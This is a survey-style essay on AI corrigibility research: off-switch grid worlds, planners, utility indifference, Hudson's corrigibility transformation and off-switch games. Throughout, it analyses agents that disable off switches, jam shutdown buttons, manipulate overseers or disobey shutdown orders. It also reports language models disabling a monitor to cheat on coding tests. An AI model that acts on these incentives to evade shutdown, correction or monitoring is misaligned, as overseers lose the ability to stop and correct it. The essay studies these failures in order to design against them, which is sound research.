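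The evolution strategy's policy would not survive re-planning. An agent in the simulation can get 1 by exploiting and 0 by completing, so if it chose again there, it would exploit. The supervisor would see this and abort the task in reality. The three patterns in the table therefore also match what one would expect from a naive, a sophisticated and a resolute agent. The naive agent goes to reality planning to behave well in the simulation, but it would exploit once there and get caught. The sophisticated agent foresees this and settles for the simulation. Only the resolute agent can carry out the deception, so an agent that sticks to its policy is more dangerous here than one that re-plans.

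### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also used two small grid worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues designed in 2017 to test the safety of learning agents. In Off-Switch, the agent walks to a goal through a square where a supervisor may stop it for good. The agent can prevent this by first going to a button that disables the switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky stands on the way to the goal. Drinking it gives a small reward, but afterwards a random move replaces the agent's chosen move 90% of the time.

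A good agent would leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky. No algorithm learned to do both in its 15 training runs (an appendix says 10). Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

Q-learning does both for the same reason. Its target assumes that the agent will always be free to take its best action later, so neither a supervisor nor drunkenness can lower the value of what lies ahead. The assumption is false in both grid worlds and happens to be useful in one. The agent's indifference to interruption is thus a mistake about its own future, much like that of an agent that ignores later changes to its reward function. (Training an agent to be neutral about how long its episode lasts is a different approach, because it works on the agent's preferences.)

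Whether a learning algorithm ignores interruptions depends on which action goes into its update target. Leike and colleagues had suspected that it depends on whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa counts against this, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions.

A designer can use this to get both behaviours right by choosing which action the agent's records show. If they show the move the agent *chose* after drinking whisky, instead of the random move that replaced it, drunkenness looks like a property of the world, in which moves often go wrong, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. If the records for interruptions still show the *executed* action, the agent goes on ignoring the off switch. But the designer has to decide in advance which kinds of interference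 the agent should take into account. The method also works only when the interference depends on what the policy would do in the current state, which rules out a supervisor who checks the policy's behaviour in other states.

These results may not carry over to *policy-gradient* methods, which are now widely used and adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Langlois and Everitt tested a basic one, REINFORCE, on a choice between three levers worth 1, 0 and −1, with a supervisor that favours the levers the policy is least likely to choose. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best lever and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose mostly the worst lever and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE averaged −0.54 with a policy unlike any of the others, and Langlois and Everitt left open what it optimizes.

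### Getting control back

An agent that expects no further interruptions may still need to know that one has just happened. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated drones that steer around other aircraft using a memory of what they have observed. A supervisor sometimes takes over the steering for a second or two, during which the drone's memory keeps updating on a flight path the drone didn't choose.

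Interruptions made the drones less safe afterwards. When Conrad and colleagues copied the memory of an interrupted drone into an identical drone that nobody had interrupted, the second drone's collision rate rose by 4.6%, even though its position was unchanged. Wiping the memory when the drone regained control made matters worse, because that also removed useful information. Telling the drone whether the supervisor had replaced its last action helped. The best design reduced collisions after an interruption by 74%, with no loss of performance in uninterrupted flights.

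This doesn't conflict with safe interruptibility, which concerns what the agent expects, not what it remembers. The training method might conflict with it, though. Conrad and colleagues removed interrupted steps when updating the drone's choice of actions, but estimated the value of each situation from what happened, including interruptions. That resembles empirical policy value, the objective that led Sarsa to disable the off switch. The training interruptions came at random times, so a drone could do little to avoid them except finish early. Conrad and colleagues measured how well the drones recovered, not whether they would avoid a supervisor who intervenes in predictable places.

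### Adding a planner

Suppose a designer trains an agent with Q-learning and then adds a planner that searches ahead at run time. In the two-room example, Q-learning gives each room a value of 2 because its target leaves out the interruptions. The planner uses an accurate model to look two steps ahead, adds up the discounted rewards the model predicts, and uses the learned value of 2 for everything after that. The supervisor intervenes on half of the visits to the second room, so the expected reward there is 0.5.

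| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Enter the second room now | 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75 |
| Stay one step, then enter | 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.90 |
| Stay for both steps | 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.85 |

The agent stays, planning to enter at the next step. At that step it faces the same comparison and stays again, so it never enters. (Lattimore and Hutter's agent with the moving horizon put off its reward forever too.) If the planner looked only one step ahead, entering would be worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and staying 1.9, so the agent would enter. Q-learning made the agent safely interruptible, but a planner that looks just far enough ahead to predict the interruption removes this property without changing the reward function or the learned values.

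The result depends on what the planner's model contains. If the model predicts the effects of executed actions and assumes that the agent's chosen actions will be executed, entering is worth 2 at any depth of search. Orseau and Armstrong prove that even a very capable planner can be safely interruptible with such a model. Their planner goes through a list of all computable deterministic worlds, follows the best policy for the first world that fits its observations, and occasionally explores at random. They treat interruptions as part of the agent, so the worlds on the list contain none. But a fully accurate model of the physical world would also include the computer that runs the agent and the button connected to it.

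Designers usually add search because it corrects a policy's mistakes. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists recovery from policy errors among its advantages, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that with an accurate model, behaviour can quickly move towards the optimum. For an agent that ignores its off switch, the optimum includes avoiding interruption, so search can correct the agent's indifference along with its other errors.

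*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang et al., 2025) gives a bound that shows how the correction grows with search depth. An agent that looks H steps ahead relies on the accuracy of its learned values at most γᴴ⁻¹ times as much as an agent that simply takes the action with the highest learned value. With γ = 0.99, searching 3 steps ahead reduces this reliance by at least 2%, and searching 100 steps ahead reduces it by at least 63%. The paper is concerned with accidental errors, but the bound doesn't depend on where an error comes from. The two-room example also shows that the change can be sudden, because it depends mostly on whether the interruption falls within the search.

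Lin and colleagues also found that the policy such a system learns diverges from the one it carries out. The planner collects the training data, so the agent seldom visits the situations that its learned policy would lead to, and errors in their values go uncorrected. In a widely used system called TD-MPC2, the learned values were 15% too high in a simple balancing task and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid robot. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) likewise reports that the learned values describe a weaker policy than the one that acts. A safety proof about the learned policy therefore may not apply to what the system does. Lin and colleagues propose keeping the learned policy close to the planner's past behaviour. This improved performance, but if the planner had been avoiding a supervisor, the learned policy would learn to do the same.

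Freezing the agent's objective doesn't prevent this kind of change. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) describes a system that keeps its reward predictor fixed at run time and updates only its model of how the world responds. The corrected model reverses the ranking of some plans. Such an agent could start with a model that omits its supervisor's interventions, learn about them during the episode, and change its plan.

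In experiments so far, search often changes little. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot policy that generates eight candidate actions and picks one by its learned value. It did 1.66 percentage points worse than picking at random, largely because of one task. Even a selector that knew the outcomes in advance gained only 1.40 points over random choice, because in 82% of situations all the candidates led to the same outcome. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), choosing by learned value gained 1.37%, but most of that disappeared when ties were broken at random. None of these experiments included an off switch. Being stopped and finishing the task are very different outcomes, so search can make more difference when an agent can be interrupted.

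An agent built without a planner may still search. Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) examined an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and has no explicit model of the world. They could read its intended moves from its internal activity several steps in advance, watch it drop routes that wouldn't work, and change its behavior by altering those internal plans. The agent also began to benefit from extra computing time at about the point in training when the plans appeared.

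### Keeping the agent indifferent while it plans

One option is to deliberately give the planner a false model. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), the agent learns about the real world but plans in an altered version of it. It finds the best action there and performs it in the real world. Holtman uses this to design an emergency stop button, among other things. Re-planning does no harm as long as the agent uses the altered model every time, so the designer has to keep what the agent learns about interruptions out of that model.

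Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, show how to get a similar effect with a true model by changing the reward. Suppose the agent receives a fixed reward c in every episode where some event Z happens, and its normal reward R otherwise. Its expected reward is then

P(Z) · c + (1 − P(Z)) · [expected R if Z doesn't happen]

If the agent can't influence the probability of Z, only the last factor depends on what it does. It therefore acts exactly as if Z were impossible, although it still assigns Z a positive probability. This works for rain, which the agent can't influence, but not for a switch that it can disable. Suppose c is 0, an uninterrupted episode is worth 10, interruptions occur half the time, and disabling the switch subtracts 1. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 5, and disabling it is worth 9.

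The other approach is to make the switch impossible to disable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and cannot be tampered with by the agent. This protects the mechanism, but the agent can still plan around it. In the two-room example, the agent can't touch the supervisor's switch, but the agent with the two-step planner avoids it by never entering the second room.

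## Utility indifference and goals built to accept updates

An agent plans to avoid shutdown because it expects less utility from an episode in which someone stops it. *Utility indifference* removes this incentive by adding utility when a shutdown happens, so that the agent expects the same total either way. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI system wired to explosives, with a person holding the detonator. A system that prefers not to be destroyed would take control of the detonator before doing anything else its overseers might object to. An indifferent system would leave the detonator alone, because taking it would only make the plan harder, so the person could still stop the system.

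### A payment for shutting down

Soares and colleagues work this out for their test case with two actions and a shutdown button in between. They start from two utility functions. U_N describes normal operation, and U_S rewards shutting down. Write a₁ for the first action, o for the observation and a₂ for the last action. The agent's utility is then

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

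U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does

and the payment f is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first term adds what the agent would have expected to get without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects to get for shutting down.

Suppose U_N is 10 in normal operation. After the programmers press the shutdown button, U_S is 2 if the agent shuts down and 0 if it carries on. They press the button in 20% of episodes, but the agent can jam it, which reduces U_N by 1 and lowers the share of episodes with a press to 1%.

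| First action | Value without the payment | Payment after a press | Value with the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 |
| Jam it | 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 2 = 8.93 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 |

The agent jams the button unless it gets the payment. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this utility function won't give up any U_N to change the probability that the button is pressed. It chooses the same first action as a U_N-maximiser that is sure the button won't be pressed.

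### Before, at and after the press

The guarantee is strongest when the button is pressed. The correction term depends only on the first action, which the agent can no longer change, so it adds the same 8 to both options. Shutting down is worth 2 + 8 = 10 and carrying on is worth 0 + 8 = 8, so the agent follows U_S. Every optimal policy shuts down at this point, so re-optimizing then doesn't change what the agent does.

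The same is true after the button is pressed, even if shutting down takes several steps, because the compensation term stays constant throughout. But the agent then cares only about U_S, which is hard to specify. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping its heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, and dismantling the building would require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

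The proof covers only one action before the press. Suppose the agent gets some news, such as winning the lottery, an example Soares and colleagues mention, and then has another chance to jam the button. If normal operation is now worth 30 and the payment is still 8, a press is worth 10. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26, and jamming it is worth 0.99 × 29 + 0.01 × 10 = 28.81, so the agent jams it. If the news is bad and normal operation falls to 3, leaving the button alone is worth only 4.4, and the agent would give up as much as 5.6 to ensure a press. Such an agent might deliberately do harm to provoke a shutdown.

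An agent that chose a complete policy at the start, with the same fixed compensatory reward, would also plan to jam the button after good news, so re-planning doesn't cause this problem. The theorem's guarantee covers only the agent's first choice, and the problem appears as soon as the agent has a second choice to make.

The fix is to set a separate payment for every history after which someone could press the button, as Soares and colleagues point out in a footnote. After the lottery win, the payment rises from 8 to 28 and the agent is indifferent again. Armstrong's original version works this way. He groups possible worlds by their history up to the shutdown event and balances the utilities within each group. Anything the agent learns before the event rules out a whole group or none of it, so the remaining groups stay balanced. He uses this to prove that the agent stays indifferent however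 it updates its beliefs before the event.

Utility indifference breaks down if the agent becomes certain that the triggering event will happen. The compensating reward depends on the value of episodes in which the event doesn't happen, and once those are impossible, the formula divides zero by zero. Armstrong therefore recommends a trigger that the agent can't predict, ideally a quantum measurement whose probability never changes. A human overseer is a poor substitute because she decides whether to press the button by looking at what the agent is doing.

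### How much depends on the tie

An indifferent agent values the button being pressed and not being pressed equally, so a small error in the compensating reward can make it prefer one. If the reward is right for a task worth 10 but the agent now values the task at 10.5, jamming the button is worthwhile whenever doing so loses it less than about 0.1 in utility. Soares and colleagues make a similar point about a simpler scheme with a fixed reward for shutting down. A roughly correct reward is good enough while manipulation is difficult, but it has to be more exact as manipulation gets easier. Manipulation will probably get easier as agents become more capable.

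Even a perfect compensation term gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery. Suppose including an emergency stop lowers utility by 0.01, and without one the machines keep running after someone presses the button, an outcome to which U_S assigns −100.

- With the emergency stop, the payment is 9.99 − 2 = 7.99, and the agent's total after a press is 9.99.
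- Without it, the payment is 10 + 100 = 110, and the total after a press is 10.

Because the compensation offsets the damage, the agent leaves out the emergency stop to avoid losing 0.01. Once the programmers press the button, the compensation is fixed at 110 and no longer offsets anything. If the agent can still add an emergency stop then, it will give up as much as 102 to do so. Re-planning therefore makes the agent careful only after the press, when it may be too late to prevent the damage.

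Nayebi's separate utility for keeping the off switch working deals with this. Soares and colleagues are sceptical of a related idea, adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. The agent would still gain from doing these things, so it would look for ways to do them that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. The same worry applies to Nayebi's approach wherever its measure of access to the switch is wrong.

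The compensating utility can also give the agent an incentive to be shut down in particular circumstances. In another example from Soares and colleagues, U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the agent sees the coin and the button at the same moment. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the formula assigns 10 to "no press", and the agent also receives 10 after a press. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10, although the coin still lands tails half the time.

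Separate payments for each history solve this version of the problem. If the agent sees the coin first, its payment after tails depends on what tails is worth, which is 0, so the arm gains it nothing. (The arm has to fail occasionally, or the formula is undefined.) The incentive returns if the button responds to something the agent hasn't seen yet, as it will when the overseers pressing it know something the agent doesn't.

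### Paying at the switch

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar payment when people replace an agent's reward function instead of shutting it down. At the moment when a new reward R′ takes over from the old reward R, the agent receives

C = [best value still available under R] − [value it now expects under R′]

The agent provably acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards. The compensatory reward depends on the agent's whole history up to the switch, so it accounts for anything the agent has learned by then.

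Their example is a robot at a concert. It first gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, judging by looks, which are right two times in three. Later it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A human checks 1% of guests, and the robot loses 1 for each wristband mistake the check reveals. Without a payment, the robot gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. This earns about 0.99 per guest, while the honest policy of giving wristbands only to people who look old enough earns about 0.50. The payment cancels the reward from later drinks, so only the penalties matter. The honest policy then scores higher, but only by 0.0017 per guest (−0.0033 against −0.005).

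Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the agent has no reason to protect the compensatory reward, because it would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest cancelling only a share 1 − ε of the later reward, to give the agent a small incentive to keep the compensatory reward in place. In the concert example, the two policies differ by 0.495 in later reward, so the robot goes back to giving everybody a wristband if ε is above about 0.34%.

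### Weak and strict corrigibility

*Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, by the AI researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), calls an agent *weakly corrigible* to a correction if at least one of its optimal policies allows the correction, even if others tied with it don't. The agent is *strictly corrigible* if all of its optimal policies allow the correction. (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose axioms describe agents that maximise expected utility.) Weak corrigibility isn't enough for an agent that re-plans, because only properties shared by all optimal policies are sure to survive re-planning.

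TurnTrout's test case is a ten-step episode with three places, A, B and C. The agent starts at B, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. On the first step it can go left, go right, do nothing, or disable the correction. If it disables the correction, it can move freely for the rest of the episode. Otherwise people correct it, and it must then follow a new policy that takes it to A.

Suppose first that the reward depends only on the place, with rewards R(A), R(B) and R(C). Accepting the correction yields R(A). Disabling it yields the largest of the three, since the agent can then go to any of the places. So the agent is never strictly corrigible, and it is weakly corrigible only if A is already the best place or tied for best. If the three rewards all differ, A is best in one third of the ways to assign them to the places. With n places the fraction is 1/n, so an agent in a larger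 world is less likely to accept a given correction.

Correction is meant to let people change their minds, so an overseer will also want to be able to send the agent to B or C. The agent is weakly corrigible to all three corrections only if each reward is at least as large as the other two, so all three must be equal and the reward function is constant. Every policy is then optimal, including those that disable the correction.

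This problem is worse when the agent chooses again at every step. Suppose the correction arrives after ten steps, and at each step the agent picks at random among four equally good actions, one of which disables the correction. It avoids that action with probability 0.75 per step, so the chance that the correction still works when it arrives is about 6%. An agent that chose a harmless policy at the start and kept to it would always accept the correction.

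The reward can also depend on whether people corrected the agent. If every corrected outcome gets more reward than every uncorrected one, the agent is strictly corrigible to all three corrections. But TurnTrout changes the environment so that people leave the agent alone unless it manipulates them into correcting it. The same agent then manipulates them, because it ranks corrected outcomes higher regardless of how the correction came about.

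One commenter on the post proposed utility indifference. The agent would value corrected and uncorrected outcomes equally and assign lower value to outcomes in which it had disabled the correction, so it would have no reason to disable the correction or to seek one. TurnTrout replied that manipulation is still weakly optimal under this scheme. The commenter had already given an example in which a person is going to correct the agent at step 2 anyway, but the agent can manipulate him into it at step 1 and then erase his memory of the manipulation. Manipulating him and waiting lead to the same end state, so an agent that scores only end states may do either.

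A reward that also scores actions can penalise the disabling action directly. TurnTrout calls this a "hacky prohibition" and doesn't think it solves the deeper problem. Another commenter replied that such prohibitions may be exactly what is needed, because corrigibility is a preference about the methods an agent uses, not the outcome it reaches. That seems to me to describe what overseers want, though a prohibition covers only the actions its author thought of.

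TurnTrout sees more promise in rewards that depend on how the environment works, such as the impact penalty called attainable utility preservation. If inactivity leads to a correction, then escaping the correction changes the agent's abilities a great deal and incurs a large penalty, whichever correction it was. This works only in a narrow range of situations, though, and TurnTrout doesn't regard it as a solution. (The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes another route and drops the assumption that the agent ranks every pair of outcomes.)

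In 2023 TurnTrout added a warning to the post, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". The post treats a reward function as the agent's goal. TurnTrout argues that in practice reward is a signal that changes a network during training, more like a learning rate for each piece of data than a target, and that real policies aren't optimal. This limits where the result applies but doesn't affect the mathematics. The problem still fully applies to an agent that maximises a function of final states, for whatever reason. The ten-step environment can't show whether training produces such agents.

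### A goal built to accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a four-step method for converting an arbitrary goal into a version that accepts updates. An *update* here is any change to the agent's goal that people request through a designated channel, and shutdown counts as one.

1. Split every action a into a pair. The agent can take a and reject any update that arrives (written a₀), or take a and accept it (a₁). Rejecting is free and always works.
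2. For each action, estimate Q(s, a₀), the total future reward under the original goal if the agent takes a in state s, rejects updates, and goes on pursuing that goal.
3. Pay this amount at once as the reward for a, whether the agent accepts or rejects. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent cares about nothing beyond this one payment.
4. Add a small bonus δ if the agent chooses to accept.

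The new reward is therefore

R_C(s, a₁) = Q(s, a₀) + δ and R_C(s, a₀) = Q(s, a₀)

Hudson illustrates this with an agent that can unplug its off switch. Suppose its task is worth 10, unplugging the switch subtracts 1 from the agent's total, the human is about to request a shutdown, and δ is 0.5.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject shutdown | 10 | 10 |
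| Do the task, accept shutdown | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug first, reject shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the agent no longer unplugs the switch, because it can reject an update without penalty. It now resists only by rejecting updates, and the bonus makes it accept them instead. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not an update comes, so it has no reason to provoke one.

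Like utility indifference, the transformation rewards the agent as though it would keep running. But it bases the reward on what would happen if the agent *rejected* an update, whereas utility indifference bases it on what the world is like if no update comes. This removes the incentive to build the arm in the coin example. If the agent builds the arm and the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, the agent refuses to shut down, and it still gets 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, minus any utility lost by building it.

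Hudson's main theorem has two parts. First, the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that the set of optimal actions in each state would stay the same if updates through the designated channels had no effect on the agent's goal. Second, until the first update arrives, the agent does as well by the original goal as an agent that pursued it directly. For both parts, the original goal must not include its own survival as an end in itself. The second part also requires that the environment respond the same way whatever goal the agent has, except in whether that goal changes.

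That condition fails when people treat an agent differently because of its goal, as the overseer does when she deploys only agents she expects to comply. Hudson expects such failures to favour the transformed goal, since people are probably more willing to cooperate with an agent they can correct. The comparison also stops at the first update, and the agent prepares for that update no better than the agent that ignored later changes to its reward function.

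### What the bonus leaves out

The bonus makes the agent prefer accepting an update to rejecting it, but gives it no reason to prefer leaving the switch plugged in to unplugging it. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the transformed goal doesn't strictly discourage actions that block updates without lowering the agent's utility, and says designers should therefore make sure that disrupting the designated channels does lower it. If unplugging didn't lower utility in the example, "unplug first, accept shutdown" would also be worth 10.5. In TurnTrout's terms, the agent is strictly corrigible about its own veto but only weakly corrigible about the switch.

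If unplugging the shutdown switch brings a slight benefit, the agent does it. Hudson notes that an agent may also prevent its shutdown as an unintended side effect. The agent has no reason to repair a broken switch, since a repair takes effort and never raises Q(s, a₀). Like the indifferent agent, it would leave the emergency stop out of its machinery.

Hudson offers a partial remedy for agents that build other agents. The first agent can freely veto updates to all of them, but it receives a penalty for building any that aren't corrigible, and this penalty outweighs any possible gain. To apply the penalty, the designer needs to know which actions create incorrigible agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of these actions to later work and suggests, for now, counting those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

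The veto matters in practice. In a small grid world, Hudson trained agents to reach a goal square past a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in two versions of the world, nearly every time they received the signal. Agents that could not reject the signal learned a harder way to avoid shutdown, pressing a button that disabled the tile in 63% and 80% of runs. However, the designer has to give the agent a working veto over its own shutdown and rely on training to make sure the agent never uses it.

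Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, giving them coding tests they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it caught them. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. That fell to 1% when their instructions described the transformed goal, and they cheated as often as before. This is weaker evidence than the grid world results, because the new instructions told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the result may show only that they follow instructions.

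### Choosing again with the transformed goal

Hudson's proof covers an agent that re-plans within an episode, as long as it re-plans with the transformed goal. The definition of corrigibility applies in every state, including states the agent never expected to reach. With a discount factor of 0, the agent has no plan beyond the current step that a later choice could overturn. A corollary extends the result to agents that see only part of the world, provided they can observe their own goal. In the corollary, the agent's beliefs are part of the state, so new information moves the agent to another state where the theorem holds.

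Accepting beats rejecting by δ in every state, however unlikely, so the agent has the same incentive to accept rare requests, which a near-optimal policy can mishandle. Errors in the estimate of Q(s, a₀) don't affect that comparison, because the accepting and rejecting versions of an action use the same estimate, but they can change which action the agent chooses. The agent unplugs the switch if it overestimates the value of unplugging by more than the 1 unit it loses by doing so.

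The proof no longer applies if a designer adds a planner that sums the transformed reward over several steps. Suppose a shutdown request has arrived, and the next step will again be worth 10 if the agent is still running and 0 if it isn't. A planner that looks two steps ahead, without discounting, assigns 10.5 + 0 = 10.5 to accepting now and 10 + 10.5 = 20.5 to rejecting now and accepting at the next step, so it rejects. It rejects again if another request arrives at the next step, because the comparison is the same. The long-range planning must stay inside the estimate of Q, and the agent must choose its actions by the immediate reward alone.

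## The off-switch game: deference that shrinks as the agent learns

Hudson's agent accepts shutdown because it earns a bonus for accepting. An agent could also accept shutdown because it thinks the person giving the order knows something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with one robot and one human. The robot wants what is best for the human and is considering an action worth u to her. She knows u, but the robot doesn't. The robot can bypass her and act straight away, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

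The game is a simple case of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows. The robot has to learn about it from her behaviour.

### What asking is worth

A rational human lets the robot go ahead if u is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. Waiting therefore yields u when u is positive and 0 when it is negative, or E[max(u, 0)] on average. A robot that doesn't wait gets E[u] for acting or 0 for switching itself off, whichever is larger. The gain from waiting is the difference:

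Δ = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

If E[u] is positive, the robot would otherwise have acted, and Δ is the expected harm that the human prevents. If E[u] is negative, the robot would otherwise have switched itself off, and Δ is the expected benefit that she allows. Δ is never negative. Whenever the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative, Δ is above zero and every optimal policy waits. Utility indifference only removes the agent's reason to resist shutdown, whereas this robot has a reason to leave the decision to the human.

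This is because her choice depends on u. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield a mixture of u and 0, which is never better than the larger of the two.

Suppose u is either +1 or −1, and the robot assigns probability p to +1. Waiting is worth p and acting is worth 2p − 1, so the gain from waiting is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

| Probability of +1 | Act now | Switch off | Wait | Gain from waiting |
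|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At p = 0.99, the robot still waits if asking takes none of the human's time. But if each question takes 0.05 of it, the robot stops asking once p rises above 0.95.

### A refusal planned from the start

The robot doesn't promise to defer and later change its mind, although it may look that way. To see why, suppose it has two tasks, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Asking lowers its payoff by 0.05, and a "no" cancels only the task in question. The robot learns nothing about the first task before choosing, but before the second it sees evidence that moves p to 0.99 or 0.01 with equal probability.

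For the first task, asking is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, and both alternatives are worth 0. For the second, always asking is again worth 0.45, but acting after good evidence and dropping the task after bad evidence is worth 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. So the best complete policy is to ask about the first task and never about the second, and the robot can work this out before it starts.

When good evidence arrives, acting is worth 0.98 and asking is worth 0.94, so a robot that re-plans acts without asking. This was also its original plan, so the robot is dynamically consistent, and a resolute robot would do the same. The theorem guarantees that the robot will ask at its first choice, given how uncertain it is then, but the robot is meant to become less uncertain.

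Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a single decision. They warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. If the human is infallible and asking her doesn't lower the robot's utility, this can't do better than waiting, because waiting already yields E[max(u, 0)], the most that any information could give. But if she answers wrongly 10% of the time, and u is equally likely to be 1 or −1, waiting yields 0.4 on average, while a robot that disables its switch and finds out u for itself gets 0.5.

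### When the human makes mistakes

If the robot thinks it is wrong with probability p, and the human answers wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth p − e. Her mistakes have the same effect as a penalty of e for asking. The robot waits to be corrected only as long as it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than she is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar result for a robot whose belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(u) be the probability that the human lets an action worth u go ahead, π′(u) the slope of that function, and P(C) the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The gain from waiting is then

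Δ = σ² · E[π′(u)] − |μ| · P(C)

The first term is the gain from the human being more likely to approve better actions. The second is what the robot would lose if she overrode it at random. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks and so does the first term, but the second remains if she still sometimes makes mistakes.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, with a fallible human, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

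A designer could keep the robot artificially uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also give a case where deferring would be wrong. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car has a clear task and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

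### Playing for a hundred rounds

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds and two possible actions, with a human who can order a shutdown but can't enforce it. Suppose each action has a fixed value per round, equally likely to be +1 or −1. The robot proposes one action, and the human orders it to shut down. In a one-round game, the robot would have no reason to disobey. With 99 rounds left, it can ignore the order, do nothing for the rest of the round, and then propose the other action. The human will approve that action half the time, so disobeying is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 and obeying is worth 0.

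The post repairs this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot running. A rational human then orders a shutdown only if the other action is bad too, so the robot gains nothing by disobeying. But staying on and doing nothing is also worth 0, the same as shutting down, so obedience is now only a some-optimal guarantee, meaning that at least one optimal policy obeys but not all of them have to.

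Human error easily breaks that tie. Suppose the human never approves a bad action, but 10% of the time she orders a shutdown when the other action is good. After a shutdown order, the robot believes there is a 1 in 11 chance that the other action is good. Asking about that action is worth 1/11 × 0.9 × 99 = 8.1, so the robot stays on and asks.

The human would make fewer mistakes if she judged only small, simple steps, but the robot would then have to ask more questions. A household robot that asks permission before picking up each mug is too annoying to use, so an optimal robot will skip some questions. A commenter on the post also doubts that small steps are always safe to judge, since nobody could evaluate a plan by approving the individual bits that a computer sends over the internet.

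The post also partly defends these robots. When they disobey, they typically pause or look for more information, and they are unlikely to carry out the proposal the human has just rejected. The post suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, which reasonably describes the robot in the 100-round game, since it stays on only to ask another question.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

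The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its file-deletion example, an assistant has code that would delete files for the human. The assistant can see whether the code is legacy or modern, and the human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

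| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell from the question which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average payoff overall is 1.

The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human knows this policy, so when the assistant asks, she can infer that the code is modern, and she agrees only if the version is 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a perfectly rational human can be better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking her.

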